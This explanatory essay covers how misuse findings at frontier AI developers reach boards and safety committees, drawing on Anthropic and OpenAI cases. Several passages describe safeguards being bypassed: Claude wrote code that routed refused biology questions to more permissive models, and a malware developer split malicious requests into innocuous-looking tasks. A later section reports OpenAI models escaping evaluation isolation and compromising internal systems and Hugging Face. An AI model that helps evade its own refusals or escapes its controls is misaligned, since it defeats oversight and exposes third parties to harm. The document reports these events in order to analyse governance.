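# What boards and safety committees at frontier AI developers learn about misuse of their models

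## Misuse findings and the people who oversee the company

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have threat intelligence teams that look for customers who use the models to do harm, such as running scams, breaking into networks, spying on dissidents or working on weapons. These teams investigate suspicious accounts, ban the ones they judge abusive and write up the cases. A misuse finding is a documented conclusion that someone used a model to cause harm or tried to. The team works for the company's executives, who answer to a board of directors that is legally responsible for the company. Developers mostly keep private how much of what the team learns reaches the directors. They publish some of their findings and some of their rules for informing directors about risk, but very little that connects the two.

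In May 2026 an automated filter at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The application concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months and has no licensed treatment. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which genetically changes an organism to give it a new or stronger biological property, here the ability to spread and to evade the immune system. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the filter blocked every exchange related to these requests. Staff still investigated, partly because the text described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute.

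They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers disguised the traffic by sending it through US infrastructure and hid its content by using a service that keeps no record of conversations. They also routed questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and within weeks the platform was being developed again through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that steered biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

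The public learned of all this on September 10, the release date that The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives for the company's report. Anthropic lists the outsiders it informed but does not mention its directors, so it is unclear which of them knew before then, when they heard, or whether they got a brief summary or the whole case file. They may have had a full briefing in May, or they may have read about it in September with everyone else.

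Anthropic's written rules only slightly narrow down what its board learns about misuse. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published safety framework, covers how it assesses severe risks and decides on safeguards and releases. Under this policy, Anthropic produces a Risk Report, a written assessment of catastrophic risk from its models, every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, approve the report and then share it with the board. The report has to discuss how well the safeguards work, and a banned operator who returns within days is surely relevant to that. But the policy does not require the report to list individual cases, so the next one could have described the chikungunya platform in detail or covered it only in a general remark about account bans.

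Non-catastrophic misuse does not have even this route, because the policy covers only the most severe harms and Anthropic deals with the rest elsewhere. In the same set of cases, Anthropic described a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the supposed singles. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people. A director could read every Risk Report without learning of this large-scale fraud.

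### From a flag to a written case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the team's work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Detection can start with an automated tool, as it did with the grant application, or with the company's enforcement staff, an outside intelligence partner or publicly available information. A flag alone does little to establish misuse. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

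A person has to read the activity and work out what the user was doing. Investigators then try to identify the user where the evidence allows, though they often can't be certain. In a case of automated monitoring of Chinese dissidents, Anthropic had medium confidence that the operator was a contractor for government clients and not a state body. The team then bans the user, uses what it learned to update filters, policies and product safeguards, and sometimes tells governments, other companies or the public.

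The resulting written case can be detailed. One case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, covers accounts that used invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to promote an influencer's criticism of the United States. OpenAI recorded the tactic, the code the users requested to automate logins across several social networks, and the internal work reports they had ChatGPT polish.

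Only some bans yield a case like that. In June 2026 Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year or so, including only those where staff had enough detail to assess the attacker's techniques. It was more selective about the cases in the September report, which it says are the most notable and novel activity it has identified rather than typical misuse. A director who knows only the published cases therefore can't tell whether ordinary fraud on the platform doubled last quarter.

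A finding also covers only the part of an operation that the developer could see. Threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, as OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), and a single operator may use different companies' models at different stages. A ban also doesn't necessarily end the harm. Anthropic banned a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, with a reach of about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local hardware with local models, so the ban stopped further design work but left the surveillance in place. An entry in a director's papers that reads "account banned" would be accurate, but it would omit the continuing surveillance, which is what matters most to people in Mali.

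### Tests before release and evidence from use

Developers also test their models before release, which produces a different kind of evidence. In these tests, called evaluations, staff or outside specialists give the model tasks under controlled conditions and measure what it can do. Developers can repeat evaluations and use them to study harms that nobody has attempted yet, but they can't learn from them whether anyone will attempt those harms. Anthropic acknowledges this limit for biology, saying that evaluations give evidence of capability but cannot demonstrate that anyone would use that capability to develop a weapon.

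Misuse findings supply some of what is missing, because real users adapt. When an Iranian malware developer made a series of openly malicious requests, Claude refused nine out of ten, which would look like a good score in a test of single requests. The same user then split the work into harmless-looking web-development jobs, spread them over many short sessions, and got considerably further. The dating-app studio did not need to split up its work, because its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payment scheme. Testers could check for such cases if they knew about them, and misuse findings are one way they learn. Anthropic's in-house testers developed new evaluations for conventional weapons work alongside the September report, the first in which the company described weapons developers among its users.

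Some findings concern a company's whole range of products, and a board that looked only at tests of the newest model would miss them. Over several weeks, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because filters blocked such content on the stronger ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its best safeguards held, and estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help. That seems a fair reading, but it also means that the company's older products were assisting with a project that its newer ones would have refused.

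A large weakness of evidence from use is that it covers only the misuse a company detects. The chikungunya platform's customers kept reaching Claude through services that retain no data, where investigators see least. Anthropic also said that only one misuse case in its September report involved its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class. That case was illicit distillation, the unauthorized use of a model's answers to train another. The low count is good news if the safeguards prevented misuse. But the Mythos models were not open to the general public, which would also keep the count low, as would undetected misuse. A director cannot tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

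### Management, board, committee and trust

When Anthropic explained its governance in 2023, it began with how American corporations work. The board selects and oversees the leadership, especially the chief executive, and the leaders hire and manage everyone else. Management is the chief executive and the other executives who run the company day to day, and the threat intelligence team is somewhere below them. Directors meet periodically, read what management has prepared, ask questions and vote. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law also gives directors a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a reporting system in good faith and act on its warnings.

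A board can assign one area to a committee of a few members, who have more time for the subject than the full board does and may know more about it. For example, the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI's business has a Safety and Security Committee, which can request that the company delay a release.

Ordinary corporate law pushes directors toward the financial interests of stockholders, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh other things. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists three considerations: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors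 largely decide how much weight each one gets, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the filing gives the company "wiggle room". Anthropic pointed out the main limitation in 2023, saying that the form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It can elect a majority of the board through a special class of shares, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) treats as the company's main innovation. The trust chooses directors but does not run the company or supervise the chief executive day to day. Information about misuse therefore has to reach people beyond the board, because trustees deciding whether a director deserves another term need some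 idea of what that director knew and what he or she did about it.

### What directors need the evidence for

Misuse findings are most obviously useful when a board or committee is considering whether to release a stronger model with the existing safeguards. From the chikungunya case, it could learn that the filter blocked every request in the original grant application. It could also learn that the operator came back within days of the ban and that Claude then helped write the code for getting around Claude's refusals. A director who heard only the first finding would have little reason to ask for stricter identity checks before the launch. At Anthropic, directors would more often review a release decision than make one, because under the Responsible Scaling Policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the final decision and inform the board afterward.

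Misuse findings also matter to the budget, which boards generally approve and in which safeguards compete with other spending. In two of its biology cases, on venoms and toxins, Anthropic found that its filter had let most of the work through, by design, because the same research could lead to medicines or poisons and a filter cannot reliably detect a scientist's intent. It concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. Such programs require staff to verify customers, as well as records of what those customers do, and they presumably turn away some paying business. A director who has seen only test scores would find it hard to explain why the expense is necessary.

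Anthropic's safety framework also changes quickly, with five versions taking effect between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. When the latest version took effect on July 8, Anthropic had finished its initial investigation of the chikungunya platform, and publication was still two months away. It is not public whether the directors had been told about the case when they approved that version.

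The hardest of these decisions concerns the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that what exactly happened inside the company remains in dispute. Although the episode was not about a misuse finding, it shows why the directors' job is difficult. They have to judge a chief executive partly on the accuracy of what he tells them, and much of what they know about the company comes from him. If management says misuse is under control, directors can check the claim only against sources that management did not write.

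### What outsiders can and cannot see

Evidence about what boards and safety committees learn of misuse comes from several kinds of document, which are not equally reliable. The charter of a committee or trust sets out its powers and what information it can demand. A safety framework contains the company's promises about what it will send to whom, which the company can revise. Securities filings deserve somewhat more trust, because a company risks liability if it misstates important facts in them. Testimony is given under oath, but it tends to cover old disputes and is limited to the questions lawyers chose to ask. Press reports get closest to what people did, but they depend on who was willing to talk.

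No developer has published the briefings its directors receive about misuse or the minutes of their meetings, and even people who attend those meetings say little about them. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, confirmed that the committee can request delays to a release. He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate one, because its proceedings are confidential.

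## How management selects and condenses what directors see

Directors read board papers, which management sends them before a meeting, and seldom read case files. Several people have usually condensed a misuse finding before it appears in a board paper. No frontier developer has published its procedure for this. Large companies typically rate the severity of cases, group similar ones, conduct a legal review, write an executive summary and decide what goes on the agenda. AI developers probably do something similar, perhaps with fewer steps at the smaller ones.

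### From case file to board paper

Investigators start by rating severity, because they can't give every case the same attention. They might score each case on how much harm it could cause and how soon, and pass only the cases above some threshold to senior staff. The score doesn't show how close the decision was. If two investigators argued for a week over a case before settling on "medium", it looks the same on the list as a case everyone found unremarkable, though a director would want to hear about the argument. A medium rating can also spare managers an unpleasant decision, since a high one may oblige someone to call the police or hold back a feature.

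Someone then sorts the quarter's cases by type of harm into a table, with a row for fraud, a row for hacking and so on. The chikungunya platform would count as one biology case, though the operator's quick return and workarounds had little to do with biology. Fraudsters could use the same methods, but a director reading the fraud row would not learn that. The table also doesn't show which product the abusers used, and this omission benefits the managers of a weakly protected product.

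Lawyers review the draft knowing that courts, regulators and stockholders may later read it. Stockholders can sometimes inspect a Delaware company's board records. OpenAI, for example, is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about a mass shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Cautious lawyers remove admissions such as "we should have caught this in March" and guesses about causes, or they advise managers to brief directors orally. The removed material may be what a director most needs, though leaving it out strengthens the company's position in any lawsuit and gives some protection to people whom investigators wrongly suspected.

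A senior manager next reduces the draft to a page or a paragraph. Managers tend to keep facts more often than the doubts attached to them. For example, Anthropic had only medium confidence that the operator monitoring Chinese dissidents was a contractor, and an editor short of space would likely delete that qualifier. A short summary helps directors because they can finish reading it. It also benefits the manager who writes it, who is often responsible for the safeguards in question and gets to describe how well they worked.

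The chief executive and the board's chair usually set the agenda. Misuse may get an hour with the investigators in the room, five minutes at the end of the day, or a place in an appendix. Directors who get only the appendix have no chance to question anyone about it. The information can also reach them too late to use, since a paper about failing safeguards cannot affect a product launch that took place the month before. A chief executive who wanted the launch benefits from that delay, whether or not it was deliberate.

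### How the losses compound

Suppose five people handle a case file in turn, and each keeps half of what a director would want to know, independently of what the others keep. About 3% (0.5⁵) would reach the directors. With four people who each keep 80%, about 41% (0.8⁴) would. Most of the improvement comes from more careful editing and little from the shorter chain, since five people who each keep 80% would still deliver about 33%, while four who each keep half would deliver only about 6%.

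The percentages are invented, and the least realistic part is the assumption that people choose independently, since people in one company share ideas about what matters. If all five would keep the same half, 50% arrives. If the second deletes everything the first kept, nothing arrives. For the chain of four, the share that arrives could range from 20%, if each person deletes a different fifth of the file, to 80%, if they all delete the same fifth.

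The calculation also treats every fact alike, but editors have reasons to prefer some facts to others. Suppose facts that reflect well on management survive each of five steps 80% of the time, and embarrassing facts 70% of the time. About 33% of the flattering facts and 17% of the embarrassing ones would then reach the board. If the case file held equal numbers of each, the board paper would contain roughly two flattering facts for every embarrassing one, even though nobody lied and no single editor was very biased.

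Editors can also add useful context, such as a comparison with last year. And a short question, such as "How many of the banned users came back?", might recover much of what was left out, if a director thinks to ask it.

### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

All of this can happen without anyone wanting the directors uninformed, but *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the financial economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, describes why a chief executive might want that. In their model, a board advises and monitors the chief executive, and it does both better when it is well informed. The chief executive welcomes advice because it makes the company more valuable and leaves the decisions to him. He dislikes monitoring because he has some preferences that stockholders don't share, and an informed board is more likely to overrule him.

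When a chief executive decides whether to share what he knows with the board, he weighs better advice against more interference. An independent board interferes more, so he has more reason to keep information from it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that stockholders can sometimes do better with a board friendly to management.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the trade-off. Let A be the value of the board's advice to the chief executive, and L his loss if the board overrules him. Let p be the chance that an uninformed board overrules him, and q the chance that an informed board does. He shares his information if A is greater than (q − p) × L. Suppose A is 10 and L is 100. With a friendly board, sharing raises the risk from 5% to 10%, which adds 5 to his expected loss, so he shares. With a strict board, sharing raises the risk from 10% to 40%, which adds 30, so he withholds the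 information. Both boards then overrule him 10% of the time, but the strict board has less information when it decides.

### OpenAI's directors before November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2022 and 2023 was strict. Its job was to put the organization's mission ahead of profit, and it could dismiss the chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman, said in Fortune (2024) and on a podcast that he had made that job "very difficult" for years.

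In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), former OpenAI director Helen Toner said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She said Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he gave them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

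*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives a more specific example. According to insiders, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not mention the test to the directors.

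Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, later gave depositions in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", according to Lopatto's (2026) report from the trial. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also said they had little confidence that the information they received allowed them to make informed decisions (*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*).

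OpenAI's later directors dispute this picture. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The company released a summary but, as OODAloop (2024) noted, did not publish the firm's report. In the summary, OpenAI said that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct did not mandate his removal.

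Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited the review in reply to Toner's interview and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. He and another new director, Larry Summers, wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of nearly daily contact. They also pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Both facts make the lack of notice look less serious than it does in hindsight.

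These replies do not fully answer the complaint. WilmerHale's finding concerns why the directors dismissed Altman, while Toner's complaint is about what they knew. The finding of a breakdown in trust is compatible with her complaint, since a board might well lose trust in a chief executive who misdescribed safety approvals. OpenAI's summary leaves open whether Altman did so. The trial did not settle the question either. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, but Musk had claimed that the company's leaders abandoned a charitable mission, and its lawyers argued that he had sued too late. The complaints come from one side of a bitter dispute, though Toner and McCauley repeated theirs in testimony.

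Toner called the chief executive the board's main source of information about the company. By her account, the directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, and learned much else from two executives who brought them screenshots and other documents in October 2023. Without such sources, the directors would have had little reason to think that management was leaving anything out.

Adams and Ferreira's model broadly fits the episode. The board was strict, Altman stood to lose his job as chief executive, and the directors say he told them little. The aftermath also fits, since the new directors declared full confidence in Altman and found him forthcoming, as the model predicts with a friendlier board. But they would also have found him forthcoming if he had never hidden anything. Toner also says that some of what he told the old board was false, which is a more serious charge than withholding information.

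The model fits misuse findings less well. In the model, the chief executive wants the board's advice, but few directors can offer much advice on catching fraudsters. If their advice is worth almost nothing to him, he has little reason to volunteer such findings even to a friendly board. Yet developers publish some of their misuse cases, which a chief executive would hardly allow if he were determined to hide them from directors, and Anthropic's safety framework requires management to send the board a Risk Report. A larger problem is that the chief executive in the model already has the information, while in a company with thousands of employees a finding can stop several levels below him.

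### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder. The company banned the account but did not alert the police. A spokesperson later said the activity had not met the company's threshold for doing so, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

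On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and finally herself.

Accounts differ on who decided against calling the police. The Standard reported that some employees saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders declined. The Decoder also attributed the decision to management. Fortune (2026), however, reported that the dozen employees debated whether to call the police and decided against it themselves. All three outlets relied on the same Wall Street Journal story, so the agreement between The Standard and The Decoder is weak evidence that management made the decision.

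British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that leadership did not act. It also alleges that OpenAI deactivated the user's account but did not permanently block the user, who continued with another account. The province's account of events draws on whistleblowers but also on the Journal's reporting, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

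It is not public which leaders took part, or whether any director heard about the account before the shooting. Altman rejoined the board in 2024, so if the question reached him, one director knew. But he is also the chief executive, so his knowledge would not have helped the outside directors supervise him. He has since apologized for the company's failure to alert the police.

A board paper from the summer of 2025 could easily have omitted the case even if nobody meant to hide it. OpenAI had judged the account to be below its threshold, so the case would probably have been given a modest severity rating and listed in a table of bans. The disagreement among employees would have been lost at the first step, though it was the part best suited to directors. Directors shouldn't decide whether to report a particular user, but they might well have a view on whether "imminent" is the right test,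 and to form one they need to see some cases that fell just short of it.

### The case for filtering

Sending directors everything would be a poor remedy. Outside directors usually have other jobs, and at ten minutes per account, a director would need about 139 hours to read about the 832 banned cyber accounts that Anthropic analyzed in June 2026. Those accounts cover only one type of misuse at one company. Management could also hide an embarrassing case by including it in 600 pages of material.

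David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify about nonprofit governance, said at the trial that a board oversees managers and does not do their work, according to The Mendocino Voice. He also insisted that a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. Both can be true if "complete" means what directors need for their decisions, but someone then has to judge what they need.

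Users' privacy is another good reason to limit what directors see. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the decision not to alert the police as a hard question of balancing privacy against public safety. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and violent fantasies they will never act on, and many of the people a filter flags are presumably harmless. OpenAI defended its high threshold for alerting the authorities partly by saying that broader reporting could cause unintended harm. Showing a conversation to directors is less drastic than showing it to the police, but it still exposes private messages to more people, and directors seldom need to know the user's name.

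These are good reasons to keep board papers short and leave out names, but not to omit how many banned users returned, which safeguards failed or where staff disagreed with a decision. Each of those takes a line or two and need not identify anyone. Unless staff have their own channel to the board, directors depend on managers being willing to include this information. In June 2025, a line about staff disagreement could have read: "About a dozen employees considered whether to tell the police about a user who described gun violence; some thought we should, and we did not."

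## OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI directors with the strongest claim to see misuse findings sit on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee can hold back a new model and require management to send it reports. But OpenAI has published nothing that clearly obliges anyone to tell the committee about a particular misuse finding. Most of OpenAI's public promises to the committee concern tests of models it is about to release.

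### From insiders to outsiders

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, six months after Sam Altman's dismissal and return as CEO. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company, five of them under Altman. The committee could only advise the full board, and it had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make its first recommendations.

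A committee like that can hardly supervise a chief executive, but it should be well informed, because the head of security sits on it and already knows what the security staff have found. In September 2024 OpenAI gave up some of this direct knowledge to make the committee more independent. Zico Kolter became chair, Altman stepped down, and the committee shrank to four outside directors: Kolter, D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command.

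The new members depended on management for information the old ones had known first-hand. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. It also promised regular reports on technical assessments, contact with the safety and security teams, and "reports of ongoing post-release monitoring". The monitoring reports are the closest OpenAI has come in its publications to promising the committee misuse findings, since a company that monitors a released model will find people abusing it. But OpenAI has not described these reports, and one could be a page of statistics on blocked requests. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) summarized the committee's role as overseeing major releases, with the power to delay them. The summary may have left out the monitoring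 reports because it was so short.

### What California and Delaware secured

In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation (the PBC). Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC by appointing its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change in return for commitments, several of them about the Safety and Security Committee. The committee stayed with the Foundation.

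Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee oversees and reviews how the whole company handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It also has "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions in this area, which the Foundation and the PBC must write into a contract. Its strongest power is to require safeguards or stop a release, even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds. For example, the committee could hold back a model that passed all of OpenAI's tests because banned users had already returned to its predecessor.

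The right to information is weaker. The committee's chair may not serve as a director of the PBC, but he can attend all meetings of its board and that board's committees. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly identical terms. They entitle Kolter to no more information than the PBC's directors receive. If executives don't tell those directors about a fraud case, these terms give him no right to hear about it.

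Another clause in the memorandum, which may be more useful, requires the PBC to give the Foundation free access to its employees, research and models, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could presumably use this right to have an investigator from the threat intelligence team spend a day with the committee. Whether it has done so is not public.

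The agreements also require OpenAI's directors, unlike those of other public benefit corporations, to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Suppose stricter identity checks would keep most fraudsters from returning but cost $50 million a year in lost subscriptions. The directors would have to ignore what that loss means for stockholders. The rule is less strict than it sounds, though, because they could still argue that the money would have paid for work on the mission.

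The rule also applies only if fraud counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. Not For Private Gain is a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, and staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, signed its latest report. Kolter takes a broad view. He told O'Brien that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and his examples included malicious users who seek help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The memorandum also applies the mission-only rule to every decision members make in their committee role, which suggests that they could bring fraud under the rule by taking it up as a committee matter.

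Kolter also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change is that OpenAI must now give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court would settle disputes. The public can't read the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers or the contract that contains its approval right.

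### Which misuse the two frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework, gives the committee its most direct right to demand information. Before a release, staff test what the model can do and write a Capabilities Report. If the model may be dangerous, they also write a Safeguards Report on the protections and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The committee gets "visibility into processes", can review these decisions, and can require reports and information from the company's leadership as needed for its oversight. The board can reverse a decision.

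That wording does not exclude misuse. If Kolter asked for every case of a banned biology user coming back, management would find it hard to refuse. But he would have to think to ask, and the executives might not know the answer. The framework does not commit OpenAI to sending the committee either report. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing, it promises to validate the information and review the safeguards, but not to tell the committee.

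Some misuse evidence could still reach the committee through the Safeguards Report. The possible measures of a safeguard that OpenAI lists include how often monitoring has caught users getting around a model's refusals. OpenAI also mentions identity checks strong enough to stop banned users from opening new accounts at scale. But the framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and left influence operations to its misuse investigations. The framework has no set process for sending the results of those investigations to the committee.

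OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, covers more kinds of misuse. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and its risk categories include influence operations. OpenAI also lists threat intelligence among the ways it finds out whether a released model needs more safeguards. But OpenAI promises the committee less under this framework, committing only to present material updates of the framework to it. When staff identify an incident, they rate its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams" under a response plan that is not public. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary, are responsible for overseeing these risks.

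OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the newer framework refers readers to it for details of governance, so the committee presumably keeps its right to demand reports. That right may be harder to enforce, though, because it is written only in the older document. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the framework the developer publishes under state law, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as that framework. Much serious misuse also falls far below the figures in both documents. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, had eight victims.

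OpenAI may still change the committee's rights. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on August 18 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest risk levels. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the highest level for cybersecurity under the existing framework. At the end of September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described OpenAI's work on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no revised Preparedness Framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9. The April 2025 version therefore appears to be current, although it predates the restructuring and still describes the committee as part of "the OpenAI Board of Directors".

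It is also unclear how many people do the work the committee relies on. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### What Kolter said under oath

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

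Kolter had declined to tell O'Brien about the committee's interventions, but he described some of them when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking questions or wanting more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

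This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. The informal delays are particularly relevant to what directors learn, because executives who want to launch a model have good reason to answer the committee's questions quickly when each day without an answer may delay the launch by another day. They have less reason to hurry when a director asks about an old model in a month with no launch. OpenAI releases models often, so the committee may seldom have to wait long for the next launch, but it would have to use the review of a new model to ask about abuse of the old ones.

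Kolter's testimony does not establish which models the committee delayed, when, or over what concerns, so the delays may have had nothing to do with misuse. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or only that it found the committee's requests easy to grant.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 a serious incident at OpenAI raised the question of how quickly the committee hears bad news. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when its own models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. The case is not a misuse finding, because no customer was misusing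 a model, but news of it had to take much the same route from technical staff through management to directors.

Not For Private Gain assembled this chronology, mostly from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

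OpenAI also said then that the committee would oversee its investigation, so the committee had presumably heard about the matter by July 21. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May, June or early July. None of its published rights would have guaranteed that it was told. Briefings about releases would not have covered an internal test. Kolter's right to see what the PBC's directors see would have helped only if someone had told those directors. The committee could have demanded a report, but it would first have needed a reason to ask.

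A stricter reporting rule might not have helped much in May, when staff had not understood what they saw. June 27 is a better test, because by then someone had considered stopping the evaluation and decided against it. If the committee heard about that decision and accepted it, the directors had the information and misjudged it. If the committee never heard about it, staff made a decision with serious consequences without the directors' knowledge, as may also have happened with the Tumbler Ridge account.

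In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed six more cases and was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The process would help the committee if someone passes the reports on to it.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's answers

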